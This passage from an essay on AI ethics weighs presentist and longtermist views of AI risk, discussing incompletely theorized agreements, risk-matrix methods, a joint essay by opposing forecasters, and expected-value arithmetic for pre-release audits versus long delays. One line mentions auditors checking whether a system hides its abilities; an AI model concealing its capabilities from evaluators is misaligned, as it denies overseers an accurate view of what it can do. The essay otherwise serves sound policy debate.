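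Nobody has measured these rates, and Kasirzadeh offers her story as a thought experiment, not a forecast. Her story is a good argument for protecting the institutions that repair damage, which presentists tend to value anyway. It is a weaker argument for protecting people whose injuries have no wider effect. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications, so a futurist could still disregard the wrongly sentenced defendant if his case did not weaken the courts.

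### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Legal scholars use the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept the same rule for different reasons. Judges may agree on a verdict, and countries on a list of human rights, without settling the philosophy behind it. Stix and Maas have proposed that people who work on AI policy make such agreements too. This makes sense when a decision is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon, which fairly describes the dispute about future people.

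Such agreements can also fail. If the parties agree only that AI should be "responsible", they have just postponed the argument. Because they haven't compared their reasons, they may not notice that the agreement will break down as soon as circumstances change.

Sætra and Danaher instead propose a common method for both sides. Risk managers place each danger on a grid according to how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Biased software would be very likely but less harmful overall, and extinction unlikely but extremely harmful. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher see no need to choose between near-term and long-term risks. They give the example of a chemical company, whose managers have to prevent spills this year and also plan for a future in which nobody wants their products.

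The grid would help people who disagree about probabilities, because they have to state their estimates to use it. It is much less useful for a moral disagreement, which is hidden in the scale for harm. Two people can agree on the probability of a danger and still put it in very different places on the grid. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, someone who counts only existing people enters eight million expected deaths, while someone who also counts 100 trillion later people enters about 100 billion lost lives.

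Some critics would refuse to fill in the grid. Emily Bender has said that people who campaign about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link longtermism to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher admit that a shared risk assessment is unlikely to appeal to anyone who thinks this. They have a slim hope that such critics might still join futurists in a few areas, such as auditing algorithms and banning military uses of AI, as Stix and Maas suggested.

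The joint essay from *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" shows that opponents can agree on quite a lot. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They all think that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons or government decisions, and that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

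*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* remain far apart on what happens after the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor devote part of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a middle ground is hard to find. The two sides' joint essay lists policies that make sense under either forecast, rather than seeking a compromise forecast. But all of its writers could sign it without revealing how much they think later people count. The essay is therefore good evidence that people with opposing forecasts can cooperate, but weaker evidence that people with opposing moral views can.

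### An audit and a ten-year delay

The essay proposes that independent auditors regularly evaluate the most advanced AI systems during training and again at the end. Suppose a final audit delays a system by two weeks. In the earlier examples, a million patients died because of a year's delay, so about 38,000 would die because of a two-week delay. If only the eight billion existing people count, the audit saves more lives than are lost to the delay as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 200,000.

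That isn't much to ask of an audit, and it leaves out any other benefits. Auditors might also find that the system gives dangerous medical advice or treats black patients worse than white ones. A presentist who cares about those harms and a futurist who cares about extinction can both support the audit without having to persuade each other.

The two sides would still have to decide what the auditors test. If auditors have 100 working days, each day spent looking for racial bias leaves one less for checking whether the system hides its abilities. This is an ordinary budget dispute, and they could settle it by hiring more auditors.

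A ten-year delay is much harder to agree on. At the same rate, ten million patients would die because of it. Someone who counts only existing people would find it worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800, while someone who counts 100 trillion later people equally would need a reduction of only one in ten million. If the true reduction lies between these, more discussion of the facts won't settle the disagreement. A leading country also couldn't manage such a delay alone if a rival would catch up in about a year.

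The agreement on audits could lead to this dispute. Suppose the auditors report a 1% chance that a system will cause extinction, and believe that ten years of research would halve it. The delay would save 40 million existing people in expectation, more than the ten million patients who would die because of it, so both sides should accept it. If the auditors instead report a 0.1% chance, the delay would save only four million existing people in expectation, and the presentist would want to release the system. The futurist would still want to wait, because the delay would also save 50 billion later lives in expectation.
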